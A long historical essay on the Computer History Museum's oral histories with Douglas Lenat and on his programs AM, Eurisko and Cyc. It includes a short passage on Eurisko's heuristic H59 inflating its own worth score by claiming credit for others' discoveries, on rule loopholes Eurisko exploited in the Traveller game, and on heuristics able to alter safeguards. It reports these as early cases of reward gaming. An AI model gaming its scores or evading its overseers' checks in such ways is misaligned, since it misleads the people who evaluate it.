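# David C. Brock on Douglas Lenat, the Cyc project and common-sense knowledge

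## Who David Brock and Douglas Lenat are, and what Brock recorded

David C. Brock is a historian of technology at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) was an American computer scientist best known for Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Common-sense knowledge here means the everyday facts and rules that people take for granted and seldom state. In 2018 Brock moderated a meeting at which Lenat and other veterans of the same branch of artificial intelligence told their stories. Brock interviewed Lenat over two days in February 2022, about a year and a half before Lenat's death. The recordings are a source for the history of Cyc, but they are Lenat's account of his own project, which limits what anyone can conclude from them.

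Brock joined the Computer History Museum in early 2016. The museum's *David C. Brock* page lists his posts as Robert and Bette Finnigan Fellow, director of curatorial affairs and director of the Software History Center, the museum's group for collecting and interpreting the history of software. It also lists two books about chips: a biography of Intel co-founder Gordon Moore and a documentary history of Fairchild Semiconductor. Much of his work is oral history, meaning long recorded interviews kept as historical sources, usually with a transcript. When the museum launched the center, it credited him with more than a hundred such interviews.

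Brock's writing on AI is about expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists to problems in one narrow field. His essay *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings*, published in AI Magazine in 2018, argues that the experience of the people who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s prefigured much of the excitement and commercial interest around machine learning. The museum's record of a 2017 conference panel, *AAAI-17 Invited Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) history*, similarly criticizes a magazine article that announced a "Great A.I. Awakening" and left out the earlier ones. To counter the article, it quotes Allen Newell, a founder of the field, who in 1985 called expert systems "the major advance in the field during the last decade". Brock and Burt Grad, a software-industry veteran, later took on guest-editing an issue of the IEEE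 Annals of the History of Computing about expert systems. Their notice to historians of computing, *Expert Systems and the Commercialization of Artificial Intelligence*, gave early 2022 as the planned date.

All of this concerns a movement and its commercial side. The 2018 essay predates ChatGPT by four years. A parallel between two waves of enthusiasm does not show whether Lenat chose the right method.

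### Symbolic AI and the car with measles

Expert systems and Cyc both belong to symbolic AI, which uses explicit statements and rules that people can read, instead of learned numerical weights. If such a program has the statement that Ann is Tom's mother and the rule that a mother is older than her child, it can derive that Ann is older than Tom, which nobody typed in. Anyone who doubts the answer can look up the statement and the rule behind it, but somebody has to write the rules.

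An expert system's rules come from specialists. Brock and Petrozzi (2020), in *CHM Releases New Recordings and Personal Stories with AI Expert Systems Pioneers*, give examples ranging from diagnosing infectious disease to recognizing an enemy submarine by its sonar signature. They write that people saw the programs as able to match or beat human experts in such fields.

Outside those fields the programs could fail absurdly. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) retells a story Lenat loved, in which a diagnostic program in the 1980s concluded that his Chevrolet had measles. Such a program might have a rule connecting spots of a certain color with a certain infection, but no rule that the patient must be a living thing, because no doctor needs to be told that. It would then diagnose a spotted car as it would a spotted child. This tendency to fail badly on cases just outside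 those a program's makers foresaw is called brittleness.

Adding a rule about cars would fix only that case. Someone could next enter a doll, or a patient whose stated age is 400, and there would always be more cases to patch. Lenat thought the missing knowledge was general and the same for every program. In the abstract of a talk, *Computers versus Common Sense*, he called computers "idiot savants" and said that people fall back on millions of pieces of shared knowledge. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gives some of his examples: you get wet if you go out in the rain, and parents are older than their children. If he was right, it makes sense to write this knowledge down once and let every program use it. Whether he was right, and whether anyone could finish the job, remained open questions for the rest of his career.

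Lenat's career began in mathematics. He was born in Philadelphia on 13 September 1950 and received two bachelor's degrees and a master's from the University of Pennsylvania, all in June 1972, according to a biographical file of his in SAILDART (1976), an archive of Stanford computer files. At Stanford he worked first on programs that write programs, under Cordell Green, and then moved to Edward Feigenbaum, the leading figure in expert systems, for his last year and a half as a doctoral student. His thesis program, AM, proposed concepts and conjectures in mathematics. He taught at Carnegie Mellon from 1976, began AM's successor Eurisko there, and returned to Stanford in 1978. In 1984 he moved to Austin, Texas, to start Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies. Cyc became a separate company in 1994, called Cycorp, which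 Lenat ran. He died of bile duct cancer on 31 August 2023, aged 72.

### The pioneers' meeting of May 2018

The meeting ran for two days at the museum, from 14 May 2018. The transcript of its opening session, the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2019), lists seventeen participants from the field. Feigenbaum attended, as did Peter Norvig of Google, Peter Hart, who had founded the expert-systems company Syntelligence, and Herb Schorr, who had set up IBM's AI program. Half a dozen historians also attended, one of them through a remote-controlled robot.

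Grad, who ran the meeting with Brock, told the group that the purpose was to gather information for historians, including those working fifty years later. He wanted people's first-hand knowledge, not what they had read in books, and he was most interested in the business side. Brock kept the list of who wanted to speak next, and only he or Grad could interrupt, but he described his role as supporting Grad's enthusiasms. The 2018 agenda is therefore weak evidence of what Brock himself most wanted to learn from Lenat.

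The first day covered the origins of AI and the early companies, and the second covered later companies, including Cycorp, and the industry's decline. The Computer History Museum's *AI* transcript for Session 7 (2020) is titled "Why Did Expert Systems Decline?" The meeting closed by comparing expert systems with machine learning. On this comparison, Brock and Petrozzi quote Feigenbaum as saying that when his generation went after a doctor's knowledge, "we wanted a gold bar; we didn't want gold dust". The bar was a specialist's combined rules and judgment, and the dust is the mass of small examples used to build a machine-learning system.

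Lenat had two or three minutes to introduce himself, and he used them to relate his whole career to the day's theme. He said that AM was in effect an expert system for making discoveries in mathematics, and that Cycorp was in effect an expert-systems company, though most people did not think of either that way. He then boasted, "We are the last surviving large expert system company." Gary Hendrix, the founder of Symantec and the next speaker, was laughing.

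Lenat's boast is hard to judge. He was talking about large companies, but a few minutes later Mark Fox of the University of Toronto described a system he had designed around 1980 to diagnose faults in steam turbines. By his account, it had grown to more than 15,000 rules, and Siemens was still using it to monitor over 2,000 turbines and generators. Brock and Petrozzi also write that many expert systems are now commonplace in repair and customer support. Systems of the old kind were still in use after most of the firms that sold them had gone. Brock and Petrozzi name Cycorp among the companies discussed on the second day, then write of how "these companies grew and, in the end, failed". Cycorp had not failed in 2018, so the sentence is either loosely worded or wrong about Cycorp.

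An expert system normally covers one narrow field, and Lenat built Cyc to escape that narrowness. He could still call Cyc an expert system because it too runs on hand-written rules, and it was natural to do so in a room full of expert-systems people.

### The Austin interview of February 2022

On the day after the 2018 meeting, the Computer History Museum began recording longer interviews with some of those who had attended. Brock interviewed Peter Hart in two parts, the second in August. He interviewed Lenat nearly four years later, in Austin. The museum catalogues that interview as *Lenat, Doug oral history part 1 of 2* (2022), dated 10 February, and *Lenat, Doug oral history part 2 of 2* (2022), dated 11 February. Both entries name Brock as interviewer. The interview has four linked records, a transcript and a video for each day.

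Unlike a round of introductions, two days with one person leaves an interviewer time to go through a life in order and to ask again when an answer comes too smoothly. The entries list who spoke, where and when, but they have no abstract or list of topics, so they don't show what Brock asked or how Lenat answered. The fact that Brock interviewed Lenat is also no evidence of what Brock thought of Cyc, since he may have asked the same questions whether he considered it a triumph or a dead end.

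The date matters for the comparison with large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such models existed in February 2022, but ChatGPT came out nine months later, so nothing Lenat told Brock in those two days can be a response to it. Lenat's views on that subject are in what he wrote in the last year of his life.

### Papers and tributes

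The museum's overview of its holdings, *Artificial Intelligence at CHM*, doesn't mention any papers of Lenat's, and the four linked records in the catalogue are all for the interview. Stanford has original documents from his early career. Its library's special collections have a printout of AM's program code, catalogued as Lenat (1975), *AM coding in Interlisp*, and a set of slides, Lenat (1978), *Lenat's thesis work on AM*.

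After Lenat's death, several people who had known him published tributes. In a notice for AAAI, the main American scholarly society for AI, a colleague who had met him at MCC called Cyc "visionary and ground-breaking" for its time. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, recalled in Stanford Magazine that people had thought the project "incredibly courageous, gutsy". Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, was fonder of the man than of the early work in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023). When he heard about Lenat's early program AM, he feared it would resemble a supposed translation system he had once asked about, which turned out to translate only a single story from Spanish into English. Years later he came to think that AM might have been addressing a real question, namely which of the infinitely many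 provable theorems human mathematicians would find interesting.

Brock wrote none of these, so the praise and doubts above are not evidence of his own views. The IEEE Annals, for which he had arranged the special issue, would be an obvious place for him to publish a memorial. dblp's contents list for the 2024 volume, *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing, Volume 46*, includes an obituary of the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth but no article on Lenat.

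### What a founder's memories can establish

Oral history is good for learning things that nobody wrote down at the time, such as who persuaded whom, why someone left a job, and how a builder understood what he was building. It is often adequate for dates too, and those can be checked. Lenat said in 2018 that he had spent about his last year and a half as a student with Feigenbaum, working on AM. That fits the December 1975 date of the Stanford printout and his 1976 doctorate. Fox's passing remark that Lenat had been his second advisor at Carnegie Mellon "and then he left" also fits. One advantage of a group meeting over a private interview is that people who could contradict the speaker are present.

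Lenat told the 2018 meeting that around 1984 he had realized Cyc would take "a couple thousand person years of effort", which would have meant 400 or 500 years had he stayed a professor. That implies a research group of four or five people. But the IT History Society's *Douglas B. Lenat* page reports a much smaller estimate he made in 1986, two years into the work: 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The remembered figure is nearly six times larger. Perhaps by 2018 Lenat was thinking of the work actually done and attributed that total to his original estimate, or perhaps the 1986 figure covered a smaller goal, although the page describes it as the effort to complete Cyc. His recollection alone can't settle this, but a dated memo or funding proposal might. Either figure is consistent with his reason for leaving Stanford, since 350 person-years of work would still have taken a group of five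 seventy years.

Hindsight also tends to make a career look more orderly than it was. In Lenat's telling, each project ran into a bottleneck, he worked out what it was, and the next project set out to remove it. His introduction never names Eurisko, though he spent years on it and the obituary published by Dignity Memorial discusses it at some length. He was speaking briefly, so the omission is weak evidence. But *DOUG LENAT*, an earlier profile written while he was "still a young researcher", quotes him asking how many people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". Someone who gives himself those odds expects that he will probably fail. Most of that doubt is missing from his 2018 account, in which he saw what had to be done and went to Texas to do it.

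The measles story needs similar care. It explains brittleness very well and Lenat told it often, so it is a useful illustration but may not be an accurate record of what a particular program did.

A sympathetic interviewer cannot remove these problems, which are worse in the history of AI than in most subjects. Two months before the 2018 meeting, Colin Garvey, one of the historians there, had pointed out in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) that insiders and developers wrote most of the existing accounts of the field. The usual remedy, comparing the insider's story with documents and outsiders' tests, is difficult for Cyc. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who spent the last year of Lenat's life trying to write a long paper with him, thinks the biggest problem with Cyc from an academic point of view is that it is proprietary. Marcus wanted to learn from Lenat why Cyc had worked when it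 did, why it had failed when it did, and what Lenat wished he had done differently. They wrote nearly 40,000 words, "part science, part oral history", but never finished.

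## How AM and Eurisko looked for new ideas, and why they stalled

Lenat made his name with two programs that searched for worthwhile new ideas rather than the answer to a set question. AM worked in mathematics and Eurisko in several fields, and both used heuristic search. A search program makes new candidates out of old ones, and soon there are far too many to examine. A heuristic is a rule of thumb about what is worth trying next. It can be wrong, but a program with enough decent heuristics may spend much of its time on candidates worth examining.

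### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts, such as set, equality and substitution, and about 250 heuristics. It had no concept of number or proof. AM stored each concept as a frame, a kind of form with about 25 labelled blanks called slots, for such things as the concept's definition, examples, generalizations and a rating of its worth. Most slots were blank at the start. AM's only activity was to choose a slot of some concept and try to fill it.

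AM chose its work from an agenda, a list of tasks such as finding examples of set equality. Each task had reasons attached, from which AM calculated its priority. AM took the task with the highest priority, ran the heuristics that applied to it, and went back to the list. Those heuristics could fill the slot the task was about, add tasks to the agenda, or create a new concept, whose blank slots gave AM more to do. Other heuristics rated the new concepts, and AM dropped the ones that scored badly.

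AM's route to the prime numbers began with equality between sets. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was that if things fail a test ten times as often as they pass it, a looser version of the test may be more interesting. Loosening set equality gave a test for whether two sets have the same length, whatever their contents. Three coins and three chairs pass this test, and they have the number three in common.

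Multiplication could come out of operations like substitution. Replacing each item in a list of three with a list of two gives a total length of six. Another heuristic is to look at the inverse of any interesting function. The inverse of multiplication takes a number to its divisors, so 12 goes to 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. When a function's results have an order, as lists of divisors do by length, a further heuristic is to look at whatever gives the extreme results. Leaving aside 1, the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on).

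AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes. At the opposite extreme from primes, it picked out numbers with unusually many divisors, which the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied. By Lenat's account, AM found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own. His definition of a discovery was fairly generous, since AM only had to form a concept and rate it as worth investigating. He accepted that only hindsight could show whether a concept was worthwhile, and the people judging AM's concepts in hindsight already knew about primes.

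### Heuristics that the program could change

As AM moved from sets into number theory, its results got worse. Lenat at first blamed its heuristics, since AM could not create new ones for the new subject. To fix this, he conceived Eurisko in 1976, a program that would work on heuristics as AM had worked on sets. In Eurisko each heuristic was itself a concept with slots, so any heuristic could examine, alter or delete another.

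In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat describes how the program tried to generalize a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with such a record. Eurisko therefore made a variant of H12 with "or" in place of "and" between the conditions for considering it. The variant came up for consideration much more often but wasn't useful any more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

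The best-known results came from Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player has a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The designs largely decide the battles. Lenat had never played the game before he entered the American national tournament in July 1981. He won it, and won again in July 1982.

Eurisko needed a lot of preparation from Lenat, who typed in 146 concepts on subjects such as weapons and damage. The entry for the energy gun is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. Lenat also supplied a respectable starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then altered the design, simulated a battle between two versions, worked out how the winner differed from the loser, and turned the difference into a rule for designing the next fleet. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a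 Mind of Its Own* gives the total as about 10,000 battles.

The Eurisko fleet that won in 1981 had 96 ships. In the forum post *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, collins355 lists 75 of them as a single class of slow, armored planetoid armed with missiles. Most other entrants had about twenty big ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical first exchange, the big ships destroyed about fifteen of Eurisko's and lost five of their own, leaving 81 against 15. The count then fell to 70 against 11, and two exchanges later to 46 against 1.

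Some of the odder ships came from accidents. In one simulation a lifeboat was the only survivor of its fleet, and nothing could hit it. Eurisko put a similar ship in the final design, along with a slow vessel that was good only for destroying other people's lifeboats. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if Lenat's fleet were losing, he could leave the small ship at the front, withdraw and repair the rest, and start the battle again as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered. The organizers then prohibited repairs, and in 1982 Eurisko produced a very different fleet, in which most ships were fast and had no armor.

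Lenat is the main source for all this, but a draft of rule changes offers some outside support. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) noted that missile-armed "Rocks" had been winning, to many people's surprise, and that some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result. The copy in Lenat's computer files is dated 4 February 1982. This fits poorly with the account on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research, that the organizers changed the rules one week before the second tournament. The final rules may have come out late, but Lenat apparently had some idea of the changes five months ahead.

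Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%. He left the program running overnight and went through the results each morning, deleting heuristics he thought wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, and he caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of its time. He reports no run without his interventions, so the split can only be his impression. He also mentions that a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981, which suggests that a human designer could come close to the same design.

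Lenat said frankly that Eurisko had found loopholes that had little to do with naval warfare. Under the rules, for instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit on the crew left 100, which was still enough.

### The heuristic that took credit for others' work

Eurisko's scoring system also had loopholes. Each heuristic had a worth of up to 1000, meant to reflect how useful it had been. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, quickly reached 999, and at first Lenat could not understand why. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture got a high rating, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

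People interested in AI safety still cite cases like this one, and the Alignment Forum's article compares such heuristics to viruses. The worth score was a stand-in for usefulness, and a program that keeps whatever scores well will also keep things that raise the score without being useful. A rule that happened to write its name in the right place got a high score without any intention to cheat, and that score protected it. Lenat found this difficult to prevent because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually set aside a small amount of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

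The same Alignment Forum article calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems. Eurisko improved some of its heuristics, including a few for finding heuristics. Lenat had also hoped it would rewrite the code that controlled its search, but he reports that this always resulted in bugs.

### Why AM had worked at all

By the early 1980s Lenat had a different explanation for AM's success, one that gave less credit to its heuristics. AM stored each definition as a short program in Lisp, the standard language of AI research at the time. The program for recognizing a set of sets checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout produces a program that recognizes lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM worked largely by making small changes like this and then investigating whatever the new programs defined.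 Lisp is so close to mathematics in its design that many useful mathematical ideas can be written in a line or two, and a fairly blind change to one often produces another. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

AM stalled because, as it built concepts on top of concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a small change to half a page of code seldom produces anything meaningful. The problem was worse for heuristics, some of which had conditions or actions more than a page long. For years, Lenat got terrible results when he tried to make heuristics operate on one another. The results improved as he broke each heuristic into many small slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat's 1984 paper with John Seely Brown, therefore gives the central place to representation,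 the form in which a program holds its concepts.

If useful concepts were that common, AM might have done nearly as well with worse heuristics. Lenat reported in his thesis that he had altered AM in various ways and found it more robust than he expected, which raises the question of how much the finely judged ratings contributed. But when Eurisko simulated biological evolution, random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find the causes of its successes and failures.

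Other critics doubted whether the thesis described the program properly. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as a case study of research built on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear, and found its techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat had drafted a reply by October 1982, in which he conceded that his thesis had been sloppy in places. It listed 243 heuristics, but he had often coded several as one, so by that count the program had only about 150. He maintained that the control structure was as he had described it and that the complications lay in the rules.

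Lenat's most important concession was that the obscure parts were central to how AM worked. He explained that they dealt with writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. He pointed to the same mechanism in his later diagnosis, but the thesis summary hardly mentions it. The summary presents AM as a demonstration of what a few hundred heuristics can do, so readers who relied on it would have misunderstood where the program's power came from. Lenat and Brown's paper directly followed Ritchie and Hanna's in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

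### The code turns up

For decades, outsiders couldn't settle such questions by reading Eurisko's code, because Lenat kept it to himself and later said he had no copy. The nearest substitute was to rebuild the program, which Ken Haase did at MIT. He called his version Cyrano and described the path to it from AM in *Discovery Systems* (1987). Like AM, Cyrano got from operations on sets to numbers, which is some evidence that AM's early steps were real. But Haase observed that AM's promise had not been borne out and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

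The original code came to light in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) describes how a programmer noticed that Lenat had named AM's files in his thesis and invited readers to "steal AM". A search for those names led to the SAILDART archive, where Lenat's directory held AM, Eurisko and material on Traveller. A password protected the files while he was alive, so they were still closed when Brock interviewed him in 2022.

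AM had never been completely lost, since Stanford had Lenat's printout of its code. White_Flame planned to compare the recovered files with AM documents collected by Herbert Stoyan, a historian of the Lisp language. McJones recounts in *Herbert Stoyan's Lisp collection at CHM* that Stoyan gave his 160 boxes to the Computer History Museum. Eurisko was the more important find, since it does not appear to be in Stoyan's collection.

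Eurisko runs again. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 published the source with instructions for loading it into Medley, a modern revival of the Lisp system that Lenat used, and according to White_Flame the program needed almost no changes. This shows that there was a working program behind the papers. Anyone willing to read dense and often uncommented code can now also check Ritchie and Hanna's complaints against AM itself.

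Getting Eurisko to run would not be enough to repeat the Traveller result, which depended on what Lenat discarded each morning. The files might still help show how much he and the program each contributed. Eurisko recorded who or what had created each concept and when, so where those records survive, a historian could count the design rules Lenat typed in and those the program produced. That count would be a better basis for dividing the credit than the 60/40 split.

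### From running out of heuristics to common sense

Lenat started Cyc in 1984, the year his paper with Brown appeared. Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO* gives the usual account of what led him to Cyc. He concluded that heuristic search needs common sense to drive it, and that common sense takes a critical mass of knowledge. In Wolfram's similar account, Lenat thought Eurisko could reason about anything, as people do, if it had the knowledge people have.

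This reversed an earlier plan. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) had called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck in building expert systems and proposed, as a long-range solution, that programs should learn by discovery. By 1984, the plan was that people would have to write the knowledge down first.

The way AM and Eurisko stalled gives some support to the view that programs need common sense. People often get ideas by analogy with things they know from elsewhere, but a program that knows only about sets has little to compare a set with. Lenat listed sources of metaphor and analogy among the advantages that humans still had over machines.

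But in the 1983 paper Lenat named four things that could have kept AM going: new operations for combining concepts, new heuristics, a new set of slots that would make definitions short again, or a human expert to work with. Everyday facts are not on the list, and it is hard to see how knowing that people get wet in the rain would help a program stuck on half-page definitions in number theory. He even thought ignorance had been an advantage in Traveller. Human players tended to copy the rules of real life, while Eurisko explored the game with few preconceptions, "thanks to its absence of common sense knowledge".

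So the case for Cyc has to rest mainly on the brittleness of expert systems, which is a problem whatever one thinks of AM. Eurisko supports a more modest point, that a program needs a lot of knowledge before it can begin on a new subject. Somebody had to type in 146 concepts before it could design a fleet. But those concepts were about energy guns and damage tables, and a store of everyday facts would not have contained them.

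## How Cyc was built to hold common sense, and what it achieved

Cyc is a knowledge base, a store of statements in a formal language from which a program can draw conclusions. Lenat expected that once it held enough common sense, expert systems built on it would stop being brittle, and that Cyc would then learn the rest by reading. He made the argument for this plan in the mid-1980s and never really changed it.

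### Why someone had to type it in

People leave a lot unsaid. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) borrowed an example from the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader gathers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. A program needs rules to infer this, for example that people react only to events they know about and that news of famous people reaches their rivals. Lenat thought that ordinary understanding depends on a vast number of such rules.

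Hardly anyone writes these rules down, because readers already know them. A program cannot easily learn them by reading, since it needs them to understand the text. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives the example of two sentences in which police arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". "They" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second, though the grammar is the same. Lenat concluded that people would have to enter about a million rules by hand, after which Cyc would know enough to start learning from text in the mid-1990s.

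Even if all of this is right, a million rules might not be enough, and there may be no number that would let a program start reading. The figure came from a 1983 gathering at Stanford, which Lenat described at the 2018 pioneers' meeting. Allen Newell based his estimate on how fast people commit things to long-term memory and how much they could learn by about age ten. Marvin Minsky of MIT used the number of words in a dictionary, and the computer scientist Alan Kay used the number of encyclopedia articles. All three got about a million. According to the Computer History Museum transcript, Lenat said their estimates were too low by a factor of ten and "all off in exactly the same direction". Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because none of them had measured how much knowledge a program needs before it can read.

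The plan also assumed that AI researchers already knew enough about representing knowledge and reasoning with it, so the remaining work was mostly data entry. Lenat and his co-authors called this hypothesis both extremely humble and extremely brash. By 2018 Lenat accepted that the hypothesis had been wrong about both representation and reasoning.

### Concepts, exceptions and contexts

Cyc at first used frames with slots, as AM and Eurisko had. The team planned to encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, then have 10 to 50 people add the other 30,000 or so by copying the most similar existing entry and editing it. The first article was about coke, the fuel. It was easy to enter that coke is gray, but harder to enter the article's unstated assumptions, for example that nobody would make coke from coal unless the coke was worth more.

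Cyc's concepts form a hierarchy, and the team moved each fact up to the most general concept it applied to. They began with a detailed description of irrigation and found that most of it was true of conducting water, conducting any fluid, or transporting things in general. The irrigation entry ended up with little more than its pipes, ditches and sources of energy. When the team came to rain, they could reuse the description of transporting.

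The hierarchy was also supposed to cure brittleness. Suppose a medical program has a rule that a patient has a symptom if they say yes when a doctor asks about it. The rule fails if the patient is lying, but in an ordinary expert system somebody has to think of that exception and type it in. In Cyc, the rule's author would only have to state that asking in an interview is a kind of querying. Querying relies on accurate memory, and it is a kind of communicating, which works only if people understand each other and want to communicate. By negating each of these requirements, Cyc could list ways for the rule to fail: the patient misunderstood the question, didn't want to answer truthfully, or misremembered. A general rule that only living things catch diseases would handle Lenat's spotted Chevrolet similarly.

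Lenat and colleagues chose this example themselves, and they admitted that such a list has no natural end. Further thought always produces more exceptions, though increasingly unlikely ones. A useful program also has to judge which exceptions matter.

Frames proved awkward for many ordinary statements. A slot can record that coke is gray, but it can't as easily record that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, or that one government believes another wanted something. The team therefore developed CycL, an extension of predicate calculus, the notation in which logicians write statements about "all" and "some". "Every married person married someone" becomes "for every x, if x is a married person, then there is some y such that x married y". Each fact or rule in CycL is called an assertion.

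Most assertions in Cyc are true only by default. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, except during heart surgery. The team originally gave each assertion a number for its certainty, but nobody really knew the numbers, and the scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people making them up. They replaced the numbers with simple comparisons, such as saying that one assertion is less likely than another. When rules conflict, Cyc gathers arguments for and against each answer and compares them.

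The rule about noses also fails in total darkness. Cyc handles this with microtheories, which are sets of assertions that share a context and need to be consistent only with others in the same set. One microtheory can assume good light, another darkness, and a third a story with vampires. To use an assertion from one microtheory in another, Cyc has to include any assumptions that the two don't share. Lenat compared this to living as though the Earth were flat, which works well enough locally.

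### The theorem prover that Lenat switched off

The inference engine derives new conclusions from Cyc's assertions. A general theorem prover could in principle do all of this, since it can apply any rule to any statement, but with millions of rules there are far too many combinations to try. Lenat joked that a hundred-step proof could take until the heat death of the universe.

His team therefore wrote small reasoners for particular jobs. One kind works out relations that chain together, so if a button is part of a shirt and the shirt is part of an outfit, the button is part of the outfit. Another balances chemical equations. About 1,100 reasoners monitor each problem, and of those that can make progress, the one with the best record runs next. Lenat said this design made Cyc seven or eight orders of magnitude faster.

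Cyc was meant to use its general theorem prover only as a last resort. The team found that whenever Cyc used it, time would probably run out before it produced an answer. "We quietly turned the general theorem prover off," Lenat told the meeting. As a result, Cyc can miss conclusions that follow from its own assertions.

Feigenbaum, who was in the room, saw this as support for what Newell had called his Big Switch Theory, the idea that intelligence is a collection of special skills with no general skill behind them. He suggested Cyc would probably need 11,000 special reasoners. "How about 1,200?" Lenat replied. Feigenbaum's point was a good one about reasoning but weaker about knowledge, since Cyc's reasoners all draw on the same general assertions.

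### From adjacent desks to a possible tip-off

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a search for insider dealing in which Cyc deduces that two people know each other because they sat next to each other. Here is how such a deduction could go, with invented names. A bank's records show that Mara was working on a secret takeover, that Joel bought shares in the target company before the announcement, and that the two had adjacent desks all winter. No record says that they know each other. Cyc could get there with four everyday rules:

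1. Office workers are usually at their desks during working hours, so Mara and Joel were often side by side.
2. People who are often side by side usually talk, so Mara and Joel probably talked.
3. People who talk often know each other, so Mara and Joel probably know each other.
4. People can pass secrets to those they know, so Joel could have heard about the takeover from Mara.

Each rule holds only by default. If Joel worked nights, the first step fails, and so does the rest of the argument. The conclusion gives an investigator a lead, though not proof that anyone broke the law, and the investigator can check every step.

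A programmer could get the same result with one line of code that compares trades to the seating plan. Cyc is worth the trouble only if there are many such connections that nobody thought to program, such as a shared car pool or children on the same team. The third and fourth rules would apply to those connections without any changes.

### Who paid for it

Much of what is known about Cyc's funding comes from Lenat's account in sessions that Brock and Grad moderated. In the session on the early companies, published by the Computer History Museum, he said that America had been "scared to death" of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort in advanced computing and AI. Congress responded in 1984 with a law that let competing companies do research together without antitrust suits. About twenty companies joined the MCC consortium, each paying $2 million to $3 million a year. Its chief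 executive, the retired admiral Bobby Inman, recruited Lenat from Stanford. Because Inman had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, people often assumed the government paid for MCC, but Lenat insisted that MCC took no government money until its last few years.

MCC gave Cyc $40 million to $50 million and about ten years in which it didn't need to produce anything salable. By the mid-1990s the Fifth Generation project was failing and the American companies no longer feared it. Cycorp left MCC at the end of 1994, with Lenat owning about 90% of the new company. From about 1996 to 2012 most of its money came from government contracts, first with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and later with intelligence agencies too. Large companies then became the main source of its money, and by 2018 they provided all of it. Lenat put the total spent on Cyc at about $200 million.

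Lenat said he chose contracts that would add general knowledge to Cyc. Work for the Cleveland Clinic, for instance, required the rule that pressure builds upstream when something pinches a tube, and the team wrote it so that it would also apply to oil wells. The historian Thomas Haigh asked whether the commercial work meant that the project had changed direction, and Lenat said it hadn't. When Haigh asked what the work had taught him about intelligence, Lenat said he didn't think they had learned much more.

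Cycorp then had 65 employees, most of them with doctorates in philosophy. Lenat found philosophers cheaper to hire than computer scientists and easier to teach. Brock asked whether they had used introspection to write Cyc's 25 million rules. Lenat said they "absolutely" had, by taking random pieces of text and asking themselves what each writer had assumed the reader would know. Brock did not comment, but the method has a weakness, since nobody can tell by introspection when the list is complete. A few minutes later Grad promised Lenat an oral history of perhaps ten hours, which Brock would be responsible for.

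### The million rules arrived nearly on time

Later accounts put Lenat's 1986 estimate at 350 or 1,000 person-years, but neither figure is in the original paper, which appeared in the magazine's 1985 volume. Lenat and his co-authors estimated that entering a one-volume encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years, based on 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, at a paragraph a day and about 200 working days a year. This excludes the founders' own slower work on the first 1% of the articles and half of the common sense, so the full estimate would have been higher.

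Even so, fifty people working through the main phase, from 1988 to 1993, could have put in at most 300 person-years. Lenat remembered foreseeing a couple of thousand, but he was probably recalling the eventual total rather than his original estimate.

Lenat recalled expecting to finish a million rules in less than ten years. However, Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, a blog post quoting a profile of him, gives his 1983 forecast as twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with low odds of success. By 1995 the team had entered about a million assertions, after roughly a hundred person-years of work. They had reached the planned number about on time, but Cyc had not begun to teach itself.

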